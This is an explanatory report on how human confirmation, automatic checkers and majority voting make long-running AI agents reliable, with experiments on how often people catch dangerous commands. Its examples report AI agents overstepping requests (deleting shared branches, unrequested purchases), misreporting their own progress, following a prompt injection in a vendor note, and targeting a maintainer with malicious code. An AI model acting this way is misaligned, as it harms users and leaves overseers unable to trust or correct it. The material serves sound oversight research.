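# Human confirmation, automatic step checks and majority voting as ways to make AI agents reliable

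## Why do long agent tasks fail, and what are the three remedies?

An AI agent is an AI model, usually a large language model, that works through a task by using tools to take actions such as running commands, editing files, searching the web and sending messages. A program around the model, called the harness, runs it in a loop. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes this loop for agents that write software. The model proposes a command, the harness runs it and returns the result, and the model proposes the next command. A step is one such decision or action, small enough for someone to judge by itself.

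Agents now take on tasks with hundreds of steps, and one wrong step can ruin the rest. Three remedies are common. *Human confirmation* means that a person approves or rejects an action before the agent takes it. A *checker*, or verifier, is a program or model that automatically checks a step or a result. *Majority voting* means producing several independent answers to the same step or task and keeping the most common one.

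### How errors compound

Suppose a task needs s steps, the agent gets each step right with probability p, independently of the other steps, and nobody can repair a mistake. The whole task then succeeds with probability p^s.

| Chance of getting one step right | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

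Both 0.99^100 and 0.999^1000 are about 37% because the two tasks have the same expected number of errors, s × (1 − p) = 1. When errors are rare, p^s is close to e^(−s(1−p)), which is 1/e at one expected error. A task ten times as long therefore needs an error rate ten times lower to keep the same chance of success. To succeed nine times in ten, a 100-step task needs an error rate of at most about one in 950 steps, and a 1,000-step task needs about one in 9,500.

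An agent that gets 99% of its steps right should expect to fail about 100 steps into a long task, although the same accuracy on a test of separate questions would count as solving it. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) make this point in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, where they used voting to complete a puzzle of more than a million moves. Repeated failures can also turn a task of twenty operations into one of eighty, according to Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, and every retry is another chance to go wrong.

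### What the formula leaves out

Few real tasks meet those assumptions. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of research on long tasks, calls independent step errors "a useful null model" rather than a law. People use the formula as a baseline to compare with an agent's actual results. In an example from *Benchmarking the Residual* (2026), a coding agent succeeds at each of four repairs 80% of the time, so it should complete all four about 41% of the time. If it completes all four only 10% of the time, compounding alone cannot explain the shortfall.

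Steps also differ in difficulty, which the account so far leaves out. Suppose a task has 99 steps that each succeed 99.99% of the time and one that succeeds 50% of the time. The whole task succeeds about half the time, and nearly all of the risk comes from the 50% step. A perfect reviewer who checked only that step would double the task's success rate, while checking the other 99 instead would add half a percentage point.

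An early mistake can also make later steps more likely to fail. Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a coworker, Alex Turner, where some code was, then copy the code and start a server. The agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and waited. For the remaining 81 turns, it reported that it was still waiting for a reply.

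Real agents can also do better than the formula predicts. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on long chains of dependent requests to web services, and the agents completed more of the chains than the product of the separate success rates predicts. Using an average success rate over many tasks can also make the formula's prediction too low. Suppose that in half of all tasks the agent gets every step right, and in the other half it gets each step right 98% of the time. The average step succeeds 99% of the time, but 57% of the 100-step tasks succeed, compared with the 37% in the table.

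This last point underlies a dispute about how risk changes during a task. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord proposed that an agent has a constant risk of failing per minute of work, measured by the time a human would need. The success rate would then halve with each fixed increase in task length, which is the continuous form of p^s. Ord withdrew the idea in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), after Gus Hamilton's analysis persuaded him that the risk falls as the task proceeds. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) objects that the curves cannot show this because they plot success against task length across many different tasks. A mix of easy and hard tasks, each with a constant or even rising risk, can produce the same curve. Distinguishing between these explanations requires other data,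 such as repeated runs of one task and results at a fixed point partway through. It therefore remains unclear whether an agent is less likely to fail late in a task than early.

For the three remedies, the most important omission is repair. Wang and colleagues sketch a model in which a run is clean, contaminated by an error, or permanently failed. At each step, a clean run becomes contaminated with probability q, and a contaminated run recovers with probability r or fails with probability b. The numbers here are invented for illustration. With q = 3% and b = 5%, about one run in ten has not failed after 100 steps if r = 0, compared with about six in ten if r = 25%. The agent makes errors at the same rate in both cases, and only the recovery rate differs.

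### One deletion, three remedies

Programmers use Git, a version-control program, to keep a project's history and split off separate lines of work, called branches. Each programmer has a local copy of the project, and the team shares a remote copy. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* adapts an example from the AI company Anthropic's log of incidents in which its coding agent, Claude Code, went beyond what a user wanted. A user asked the agent to "clean up old branches". The agent listed the remote branches, put together a pattern to match the old ones, and issued a command to delete them. According to Git's documentation, this kind of command removes the branches from the remote copy, so the whole team loses them there.

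Ji and colleagues distinguish two ways an agent can get a vague request like this one wrong. It can act on the wrong target, for example if the pattern also matches a branch that a coworker still needs. Or it can exceed the intended scope, for example if the user meant only the local branches.

With human confirmation, the harness shows the command to the user and waits for approval before running it. Only the user knows what "old branches" was supposed to mean, and they can reject the command and say "only the local ones". This works only if the user is there, notices that the command targets the shared copy, and works out which branches the pattern matches. *Patterns for Designing CI/CD Workflows* (2026), which covers the automated pipelines that test and release software, lists both problems, absence and inattention, among the drawbacks of a manual approval gate. The pipeline has to wait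 until a person responds, and time pressure can lead people to approve without checking.

A checker receives the proposed command, usually with the user's request. It can be a simple rule that rejects every remote deletion, which would block this one but also every deletion a user had ordered. Anthropic's checker is a language model that compares the action with what the user authorised. Anthropic explains that it would block this deletion because the request was vague, the action was destructive and irreversible, and the user may have meant only local branches. The agent receives the refusal and can look for a safer way, such as listing the candidate branches and asking the user. Nobody needs to be at the keyboard for the checker to block an action, but it can judge what the user wanted only from the user's words.

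For a vote, the harness gives the same request and repository state to, say, five copies of the model, and each proposes a next action without running it. If four propose deleting local branches and one proposes deleting remote ones, the harness chooses the local deletion, and the user may never learn of the near miss. If the wording of the request leads three of the five to propose deleting remote branches, the harness chooses the wrong action. The harness also needs a way to recognize equivalent proposals, because two differently written commands can delete the same branches.

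Voting can also happen at the end of the work. In *self-consistency*, one model produces several lines of reasoning and the harness keeps the most common final answer. This suits questions with short answers. It would not help here unless each run had its own copy of the repository, because any run that got it wrong would have deleted the branches before the harness counted the votes.

### Misses, false blocks and costs

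A human or automatic reviewer can let a wrong or dangerous step through, which is a *miss* (a false negative, in statistics), or stop an acceptable step, which is a *false block* (a false positive). The miss rate is the share of wrong or dangerous steps that the reviewer lets through, and the catch rate is the share it stops, so the two add up to 100%. The false-block rate is the share of acceptable steps that the reviewer stops.

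The catch rate is a share of the dangerous steps, while the false-block rate is a share of the harmless ones. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 steps, ten of them dangerous, and the reviewer has a catch rate of 80% and a false-block rate of 2%. The reviewer stops 8 dangerous steps and about 20 harmless ones, so most of the interruptions are mistakes even though the reviewer judges 98% of the harmless steps correctly. Judging a reviewer takes both rates, since one who rejects everything has a catch rate of 100%.

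If a reviewer catches a share c of the wrong steps (the catch rate) and the agent then corrects each of them, the error rate per step falls from (1 − p) to (1 − p)(1 − c). At p = 99% and c = 80%, it drops from 1% to 0.2%, which raises the success rate of a 100-step task from 37% to about 82%. This estimate is generous because it assumes that the agent repairs every error the reviewer catches and that the misses are scattered at random.

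Voting selects an action rather than blocking one, but it can lead to similar errors. The majority can choose a wrong action, even when some votes are for the right one. A harness can also stop and ask a person when the vote is split.

The drawbacks of these remedies are automation loss, extra computing and delay. *Automation loss* is the work, waiting and interruption that return to people because the agent may not proceed alone. Human confirmation needs almost no computing, but it causes heavy automation loss, and the delay lasts until someone answers. Chen and colleagues observe that a long, unattended run rules out reviewing every action before it runs. A model used as a checker adds at least one call for each step it examines, plus any retries when it wrongly blocks a step. Five copies of an agent use roughly five times the computing of one, but they can run in parallel, so the delay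 need not grow in proportion.

### Random and systematic errors

Some errors differ between runs, and others recur in every run. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that a success rate cannot distinguish an agent that fails predictably on specific tasks from one that fails at random equally often. For example, two agents could both succeed 80% of the time, even though one has a one-in-five chance of failing at any task and the other always fails at the same fifth of the tasks.

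Rabanser and colleagues measure this by running each task several times, taking its share of successes p̂, and averaging (2p̂ − 1)² over all tasks. The agent that fails at random scores 0.36. The one that fails predictably scores 1, the maximum, because each of its tasks either always succeeds or always fails, and the measure counts both as consistent.

Voting works against random errors. If a copy of the agent only occasionally takes "old branches" to include the remote ones, the other copies will usually outvote it. But if the model nearly always reads the phrase that way, adding copies will only make the wrong answer look better supported. A person or a separate checker can still catch this kind of error, provided they do not share it. A checker built on the same model as the agent may well misread the phrase too. Models, samples or reviewers have *correlated errors* when they make mistakes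 on the same cases more often than they would by chance. Such errors weaken any remedy that relies on a second opinion.

### Correcting and undoing

Detecting an error and correcting it are separate steps. For each failed run they study, Wang and colleagues record who noticed a deviation, what response followed, and whether it fixed the problem. A user who rejects the branch deletion can also tell the agent what to do instead. An automatic checker detects the problem but leaves the correction to the agent, which may propose an equally bad action. A majority vote replaces a minority answer without establishing that it was wrong.

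How much a miss matters depends on whether anyone can undo the action. An *irreversible action* is one that nobody can undo with acceptable effort or expense, such as deleting data that has no copy. Deleting a branch is a borderline case. Many teams keep their remote repositories on GitHub, where a programmer can propose merging a branch's changes through a "pull request". GitHub's *Deleting and restoring branches in a pull request* describes a button that restores such a branch once the request is closed. If a branch never had a pull request, recovering it may depend on a colleague still having a copy. The same cleanup command can therefore cause a nuisance or a real loss, depending on which branches its pattern matched.

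The severity of the harm matters, as well as whether it can be undone. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that an automatic check would replace routine approval prompts for most subscribers, and it grades harm from 0 to 10. Overwriting a scratch file is a 0, deleting rows from a live database is a 7, and leaking a company's entire source code is a 10.

Someone can review a reversible step afterwards by running the tests, looking at the result, and going back to an earlier state if necessary. An irreversible step has to be reviewed before the harness runs the command, because rolling the agent back doesn't undo effects outside it. As Wang and colleagues put it, "a sent message stays sent", and an agent restored to the moment before a payment may make the payment again.

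## How often does a person who is asked to confirm catch the error?

### What a prompt shows and what approval permits

Until the default changed in August 2026, Claude Code asked for approval before every command or file change, as Anthropic explained when it introduced the automatic check. The user sees the text of the command and a few options. Snowflake's *Permission modes*, a manual page for the data company's agent, lists four: allow the call once, allow that tool for the rest of the session, allow it permanently on that machine, or reject the call and let the agent try something else.

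Many people allow a tool for the whole session or permanently, which also approves later commands that nobody has read. By June 2026, according to Anthropic, about half the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets certain shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) run without a prompt. Many of these rules allow any program written in a language such as Python, which comes close to allowing anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission prompts turned off.

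The prompt also leaves out much of what a reviewer needs to know. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agent failures and finds that user review played a part in 105. In 80 of these, the user had allowed actions without a prompt, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative (some reports are in both groups). A prompt normally shows a command but not its effect on the user's files. For example, a user who approves the routine-looking command "python3 setup.py" agrees to run whatever code the script contains.

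To judge a command, a person may need to know what the agent did earlier. In an example from *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the totals. Instructions hidden in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. Later, the agent asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name are fine, so only someone who knew where the file's contents came from would have a reason to refuse.

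### Anthropic's experiment

In August 2026 Anthropic published an experiment that directly measured how often people catch a dangerous command. The company hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study, in an environment set up for the purpose. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approval was harmless because only the displayed text had changed.

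The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic's automatic checker blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that the checker blocked 800 commands that a person had approved, and that people stopped 6 that the checker had allowed. By subtraction, 137 commands were stopped by both and 110 by neither.

| | Checker blocked | Checker allowed | Total |
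|---|---|---|---|
| Person rejected | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

With this many testers, chance alone would move the 13.6% by only about two percentage points either way. People stopped 6 of the 116 commands that the checker allowed. If people and the checker had missed commands independently, people would have stopped about 16, so the commands that the checker missed were also harder than average for people. Requiring approval from both would have raised the catch rate only from the checker's 89.0% to 89.6%.

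People stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts, while the checker's rate stayed flat. Fatigue could explain the drop, but so could differences between the people in each group, because each tester met only one planted command. Someone who clicks through quickly reaches the fiftieth prompt sooner, so the late group may include more people who were never reading carefully. Anthropic does not report how many testers were in each group or whether it randomized when the planted command appeared.

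Another reason for caution is that Anthropic sells Claude Code and published the result to justify a change to the product. An outside vendor recorded the decisions, which helps, but Anthropic still decided what to publish. The testers were also paid to work on projects that weren't their own, in an environment where they had nothing to lose. A programmer whose own database is at stake has more reason to read a command. On the other hand, the testers knew they were being evaluated, which tends to make people more careful, so the result could be biased in either direction.

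Because each person saw only one planted command, the experiment also can't show how the misses are distributed. Perhaps every tester has about a one-in-seven chance of catching a dangerous command, or perhaps one tester in seven catches nearly all of them and the rest catch none. An organisation could do much better by choosing its reviewers only if the second is true. The experiment also gives no false-block rate for people or the checker, and judging either requires that rate as well as the catch rate.

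Simon Willison, a programmer who has long warned about the security of coding agents, agreed in a post the day after Anthropic's announcement that asking people to click "OK" every few steps will not produce safe behaviour. But he pointed out that the checker would still have let 11% of the dangerous commands through.

### Approval rates and flagged sessions

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many users click by reflex, but acknowledges that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands. An attentive reviewer would approve nearly all of those too, so the high approval rate alone doesn't show that users are clicking by reflex.

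The planted commands are better evidence than the approval rate, because someone has to know which commands were dangerous to tell a careful reviewer from a careless one. Suppose 10 out of 10,000 prompts are for dangerous commands. One reviewer reads everything and rejects all 10, along with 290 harmless commands for being clumsy or unnecessary. Another rejects 300 prompts at random and will probably stop none of the 10. Both approve 97% of the prompts, so their approval rates don't show which one catches the errors.

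Anthropic also found that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before starting work. People do object when they have an opinion about what they are shown. But a user may reject a plan only because they want a different feature or a simpler approach, so attention doesn't fully explain the gap between 39% and 3%.

A third set of data comes from real sessions in May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, from accounts whose owners had agreed to this use of their data. Anthropic had a model grade each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Harmful actions of severity 7 or above that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of sessions with the automatic check. The difference held at every severity level Anthropic tested.

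This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose how to work instead of being assigned at random. Those who kept manual approval may have done so because they were working on riskier systems. The comparison also uses only flagged sessions. If the safety systems also flag sessions in which the checker blocked a bad command, those sessions increase the total without adding any harm, which makes the checker's percentage look better. The figures agree with the experiment but would be weak evidence on their own.

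Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that a business runs on. There is a case for this advice, since an 11% miss rate is high when a single error can take down a live service, and an engineer who sees one prompt about a familiar system may read it far more carefully than a tester who has just clicked through fifty. However, the experiment did not test such an engineer, and its testers missed more than four out of five dangerous commands even early in a session. Prompts probably need to be rare for people to review them well, but these figures give little reason to think that is enough.

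### Experiments by other groups

Other tests have found much higher catch rates under different conditions. Hossain and colleagues recruited 80 unpaid volunteers and gave each of them 12 requests from an agent, half of which broke the user's stated instructions. The volunteers were in four groups of 20, each with a different interface:

- With a conventional prompt, which gave a short description of the action, people caught 45% of the unsafe requests.
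- When the prompt also gave the exact details of the command, they caught 57%.
- With the user's original instructions and a full log of earlier steps as well, they caught 68%.
- The fourth interface contained the same facts as the log but joined the relevant ones into a statement of what the action would do, for example that the attachment came from raw invoice rows. This group caught 76%.

The false-block rate rose from 8% with the conventional prompt to 14% with the fourth interface, and the median time per decision rose from 16 to 33 seconds. Most of the improvement came from giving people the information at all. The further improvement from the log to the statement could be due to chance, since the 95% interval for the difference includes zero. When violations depended on a chain of several earlier steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests in each of these two groups.

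In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and errands. Of its 18 actions, 7 went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of this overreach and approved 94% of the required actions. Nearly nine in ten people approved one of the seven, an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, which many users would welcome. Excluding that call, people blocked about 68% of the overreach.

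Yan's second group saw only 10 prompts, because a model had already approved 8 routine actions. All 7 overreach actions still reached the participants, who blocked 53.9% of them. Removing routine prompts did not raise the catch rate, at least over such a short session. A third group wrote standing rules in advance and chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules. When the agent asked, they approved two-thirds of the overreach actions.

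The largest collection of decisions comes from a browser game, described in scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*. Players approve or deny a coding agent's commands under time pressure, and about 34% of the commands are threats. Over more than 40,000 runs, the average player missed a third of the threats. Players missed only 11.7% of obviously destructive commands, such as deleting everything on the disk, but 35% of commands that went beyond the task, such as reading stored passwords and keys. About a fifth of players caught every threat while blocking at most one in five safe commands.

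The threat players missed most often was "npm run analyze", which runs a script stored in the project. They approved it 65% of the time, even though the agent's log just above the prompt showed the script, including the part that sent data to an outside server.

| Test | Share of actions that were bad | Catch rate | False-block rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | one per session | 14% | not reported |
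| Hossain and colleagues, conventional prompt | 50% | 45% | 8% |
| Hossain and colleagues, statement of consequences | 50% | 76% | 14% |
| Yan, approval of every action | 39% | 60% | 6% |
| scalex.dev, browser game | about 34% | 66% | no overall figure |

In the tests with high catch rates, a third to a half of the actions were bad, which constantly reminded participants that "no" could be the right answer. The game also told its players to look for threats. Anthropic's testers met one dangerous command among many ordinary ones, which is closer to real work. The tests differ in too many other ways to show how much this mattered. For example, buying unrequested travel insurance is much less serious than wiping a disk. Still, the most likely explanation is that people can recognise most dangerous commands when they look for them, but mostly don't look during routine work.

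The difference between the top and bottom of that range is large over a long task. For the earlier example of an agent that gets 99% of its steps right and repairs every error a reviewer catches, a 14% catch rate raises the chance of completing 100 steps from 37% to about 42%, and a 76% catch rate raises it to about 79%.

Two further studies looked at people who were busy with a task of their own. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) had 303 participants do jobs such as picking the best candidate from a set of résumés, with help from agents that the researchers had secretly compromised. Afterwards, they asked participants whether anything had seemed unusual. Only 8.6% of those who had seen a one-time disclaimer had noticed a problem, and the technical professionals in that group did no better than the others. This figure is about as low as Anthropic's result, but it is not directly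 comparable with the rates in the table because it measures how many people noticed a problem, rather than how many approved an action.

*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) followed 36 people overseeing agents whose work contained hidden defects. Although the participants tested the agents' work and looked at the results, they did not gather the specific evidence needed to reveal a defect that caused no visible error. Their confidence stayed about the same from task to task even though their success in finding defects varied widely, so a reviewer's feeling of having checked properly is a poor guide to whether they caught the error.

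In at least one real case, a person stopped a dangerous agent, though a single case can't show how often this happens. During tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, an agent running Anthropic's model Mythos 5 targeted the maintainer of a software project with malicious code, without specific instructions to deceive anyone. Scientific American reported that the maintainer rejected the code. Maintainers decide which outside contributions a project accepts, so refusing code is a normal part of their job, whereas a user clicking through an agent's prompts mostly wants the work to continue.

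### Fatigue, over-trust and lost skill

*Approval fatigue* is the decline in attention when a person has to approve many actions, nearly all of them harmless. Tiredness contributes to it, but so do incentives. If one prompt in a thousand is dangerous, a reviewer who spends 33 seconds on each, like the most successful group in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, needs about nine hours to check them all. Someone who approves each prompt in a second saves almost all of that time and is right 999 times. Nothing corrects the habit until the dangerous command arrives. Hossain and colleagues expect habituation to become the main risk where violations are rare, a condition their experiment did not reproduce.

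A second reason people miss errors is that they trust automated systems too much and accept their suggestions even when the suggestions are wrong, which psychologists call *automation bias*. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports on interviews with 17 experienced developers, most of them at one large company. The developers aimed for efficient rather than perfect oversight. For example, some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct.

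The agent's own account of its work can encourage this trust. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes a participant who used an agent to order food. The agent's log listed three items as added to the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart contained only two. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent had followed a reasonable process.

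The third mechanism, loss of skill, is slower. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that the more an automated system can do, the more its human operator loses the skills and situational awareness needed to step in. The operator is then least prepared when the system fails. Loss of skill cannot explain a drop from 17% to 5% within one session, but it may affect whether a programmer who has let agents write all the code for a year can still judge that code.

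In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". They also describe a possible feedback loop, since developers often use people's approvals to evaluate agents and may use them in training. If tired reviewers approve whatever reads smoothly, training on those approvals will favour confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which make careful review even less likely.

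The case for long-term damage is weaker than the case for fatigue. Mitchell and colleagues rely largely on research into other kinds of automation and AI use, including early results on people who write essays with language models. They also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they learned to judge search results. They reply that a search engine returns documents for the user to assess, whereas an agent takes actions, and the user has to keep track of a whole plan while the agent carries it out. This is a good reason to expect adaptation to be harder, but it does not show that people will fail to adapt.

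Some apparent misses occur because reviewers disagree about what counts as risky, not because they are inattentive. For *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), reviewers labelled 125 agent actions with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52, which means they achieved about half of the possible agreement beyond chance. Such disagreement is less of a problem for Anthropic's experiment, which used commands meant to be clearly dangerous, than for Yan's, where a user might want the lounge pass.

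### Proposed remedies

Mitchell and colleagues want developers and employers to consider the reviewer's attention as seriously as the agent's abilities when they design these systems. Some of their proposals require deliberate effort from reviewers at important moments. Reviewers might record their own decision before seeing the agent's recommendation, or answer a question such as what assumption their approval rests on. Other proposals save attention, for instance by showing related changes together once the agent has finished a unit of work, or by automating checks that need no judgement.

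Mitchell and colleagues also suggest measuring how well people review. Software can detect reviewers whose decisions get faster while their approval rate stays the same, or an employer can plant known errors, called *canaries*, and give a reviewer who misses one a break or more training. Anthropic's experiment in effect gave each of 1,053 people one canary. Regular canaries would also make bad commands more frequent, which might keep reviewers alert. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that people may learn to satisfy the measure instead of reviewing well.

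Under the remaining proposals, organisations would enforce breaks, rotate people between tasks, have them practise regularly without AI, and reward scrutiny instead of output. They would also bar anyone who benefits from an action's approval from approving it. This last rule is hard to apply to ordinary users of coding agents, because they are reviewing work that they asked for and want finished.

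Mitchell and colleagues' position paper did not test this package of interface changes, but experiments on individual changes give mixed results. In the study by Li and colleagues, a reminder beside every response raised the share of people who noticed a compromised agent from 8.6% to 20%, and an alert that interrupted the work raised it only to 25%.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built an interface that shows a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The 12 participants found errors faster with it, but their overall accuracy did not meaningfully improve. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right.

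Involving people earlier may help more. *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of supervising an agent on live websites, with 48 participants. Agents took fewer problematic actions when the strategy was built around a plan. But once a problematic action was visible, the plan-based strategies did not improve people's ability to correct it to the same degree.

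## At which steps should an agent stop and ask?

### A rule for asking

A question is worth asking when the harm it is likely to prevent outweighs its cost. Let p be the probability that the proposed action is wrong, c the chance that the person catches it, L the loss avoided by stopping a wrong action, and k the cost of asking, including reading time, interruption and delay. The agent should ask when

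p × c × L > k.

Suppose that 2% of an agent's proposed actions are wrong and each question takes 30 seconds. The table shows how much time one question saves on average. These numbers and the losses in the table are invented.

| Action | Loss if wrong | Saved if c = 50% | Saved if c = 14% | Saved if c = 5% | Catch rate needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit a file that Git can restore | 10 minutes | 6 seconds | 2 seconds | under 1 second | impossible |
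| Change a shared setting | 2 hours | 72 seconds | 20 seconds | 7 seconds | 21% |
| Delete the only copy of a branch | 20 hours | 12 minutes | 3.4 minutes | 72 seconds | 2% |

The agent should make the file edit without asking, because even a perfect reviewer would save only 12 seconds. It should ask about the deletion even if the reviewer catches few errors. Asking about the shared setting is worthwhile if reviewers catch half the errors, but not if they catch only the 14% that Anthropic measured in its experiment, or the 5% it measured late in a session.

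Each question may also make the person less attentive to the next. If 50 routine questions lower the catch rate from 17% to 5%, a later question about the branch deletion saves about three minutes less than it would have, which is small compared with the 25 minutes spent answering the 50 questions. But if the later action could destroy 1,000 hours of work, asking about it saves 2.4 hours less on average. These figures assume that the questions caused the whole drop, which Anthropic's experiment did not establish.

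The rule also leaves out false blocks. If the reviewer rejects 8% of acceptable actions and each rejection wastes five minutes, this adds an average of about 24 seconds to every question, nearly doubling the time it takes.

Asking for confirmation can be worthwhile and still give little protection. A person who catches 14% of wrong deletions approves the other 86%. Copying the branch first might take a minute and would reduce the loss from 20 hours to a few minutes, even if nobody was paying attention. When the agent can make a backup, doing so is often better than asking.

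How much a question disrupts work depends on what else the agent and the person have to do. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models several agents that can ask the same person and lack some piece of information, such as the longest acceptable delivery time for a purchase. The model counts the interruption, the time spent answering and the delay separately. An agent can search old records for the answer, ask the person, or continue with work that doesn't depend on the answer.

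It can be better for an agent to ask sooner when it has other work to do while it waits. In one example, adding one unit of independent work changes the best first move from searching to asking, and the chance that the person has to answer a question rises from 50% to 75%. Minimizing the number of questions is therefore the wrong goal. However, the model assumes that the person's answers are always correct, which is a much safer assumption for a delivery deadline than for the approval of a dangerous command.

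### How long should an agent work between checks?

In a long task, most steps are too minor to ask about individually, but an unnoticed error can spoil everything after it. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) worked out how many steps an agent should take before someone looks at the result. Because the user checks only after a group of steps, this approach suits work that the agent can redo.

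The researchers first watched eight people use three existing agents on five tasks, which included filling a shopping cart, turning scanned invoices into a spreadsheet and playing the cooking game Overcooked. For most tasks, people saw the result only at the end, and seven of the eight disliked this. They usually dealt with errors in four stages:

- Confirmation: they compared the final screen with what they had wanted.
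- Diagnosis: if it looked wrong, they went back to the beginning and inspected the steps in order until they found the first error.
- Correction: they told the agent how to fix that step.
- Redo: they waited while the agent repeated it and everything after it.

Zhou and colleagues used this pattern to calculate expected time. Suppose a person last verified step i and next checks after step j. Confirming the result at j takes some time. If the first error was at step m, the person must also inspect steps i + 1 to m and correct step m, and the agent must redo steps m to j. The model averages this time over the possible values of m, weighted by their probabilities, and adds the expected time for the rest of the task. An algorithm does this for every pair of checkpoints, working backwards from the end, and chooses the schedule with the lowest total expected time.

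Frequent checks waste time confirming work that is usually fine, while rare checks mean searching a long history and redoing many steps after an error. A simplified version of the calculation shows both effects. It uses values from one of the researchers' simulations, in which the agent gets each step right 91% of the time, a confirmation takes 10 seconds, inspecting one step takes 3 seconds, and redoing one takes 10 seconds.

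| Steps between checks | Extra time per correct step |
|---|---|
| 1 | 11.2 seconds |
| 2 | 7.0 seconds |
| 4 | 5.9 seconds |
| 8 | 7.3 seconds |
| 16 | 12.3 seconds |

When errors are fairly rare, the best interval is roughly

√(2 × confirmation time ÷ (error rate × (inspection time + redo time))),

which is about four steps here. An agent with a quarter of the error rate could work about twice as long between checks. The full model also allows for steps of different difficulty and puts more checkpoints where errors are likely. For a 16-step task, it recommends checking almost every step if the agent is right 70% of the time or less, and only once, at the end, if it is right 99% of the time.

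To test the model, Zhou and colleagues had 48 people from a university supervise a simulated agent in shopping, image editing and Overcooked tasks of 8 to 16 steps. Each person did each kind of task twice, once with the model's checkpoints and once with confirmation only at the end. The checkpoints cut the average time from 264.7 to 228.9 seconds (13.54%). People spent more time on confirmations in total, although each one was quicker, but they saved more time than that diagnosing errors and redoing steps. Thirty-nine participants (81%) preferred the intermediate checks, and 7 preferred confirmation at the end.

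Checkpoints cut the time by about 29% when the error came early and by about 2% when it came in the middle. When it came late, they increased the time by 4.5%, because people had already confirmed several stretches of correct work and there was little left to redo.

The 13.54% probably overstates the saving in ordinary use, because every paired trial contained an error. At the accuracy the researchers assumed, about a third of runs would contain no errors, and the extra checks would only add time to those runs. The participants also compared the checkpoints only with confirmation at the end. The evidence on other schedules comes from simulation. Simulated runs with randomly placed checks took longest when the checks were very rare or very frequent, and the model's schedule did slightly better than the best random one.

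The model accounts only for lost time and treats a wrong step as something to redo, so it can't be used to decide when to check before actions that are hard to undo, such as sending an email or deleting data. Zhou and colleagues suggest that future versions should require a check before high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent is.

### Every action, the plan, high stakes or uncertainty

If an agent asks before every action, a person has the chance to stop any error as long as they keep reading the requests, but confirming each step of a 1,000-step task would take up their whole working day.

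An agent that asks the user to approve its plan needs to ask only once, before the work starts. This is well suited to catching misunderstandings of the goal, which affect every later step. For the request to "clean up old branches", a plan that mentioned the remote copy would let the user object before the agent had written a command. People seem to engage with plans, since Claude Code users reject them far more often than they reject permission prompts. But acceptance varies between systems. *Waypoint* (2026), which presents a tool for reviewing an agent's plan, cites HULA, a system whose users approved 82% of its plans.

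A good plan doesn't ensure that the agent will follow it. *Waypoint* also cites interviews with developers who assumed the agent had kept to the plan and so reviewed the code less carefully. It cites research showing that a plausible plan can increase misplaced trust. The tool keeps the approved plan and attaches evidence of what the agent did, so that the user can compare them afterwards. This helps when the work can be undone, but the comparison would come too late for a deleted branch.

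An agent could instead ask only before irreversible or high-stakes actions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined about a million actions by agents that customers had built on the company's models, and a model judged 0.8% of them irreversible. At that rate, a 1,000-step task would need eight questions, or four minutes of reading. The share will be much higher for an agent whose job is to send emails.

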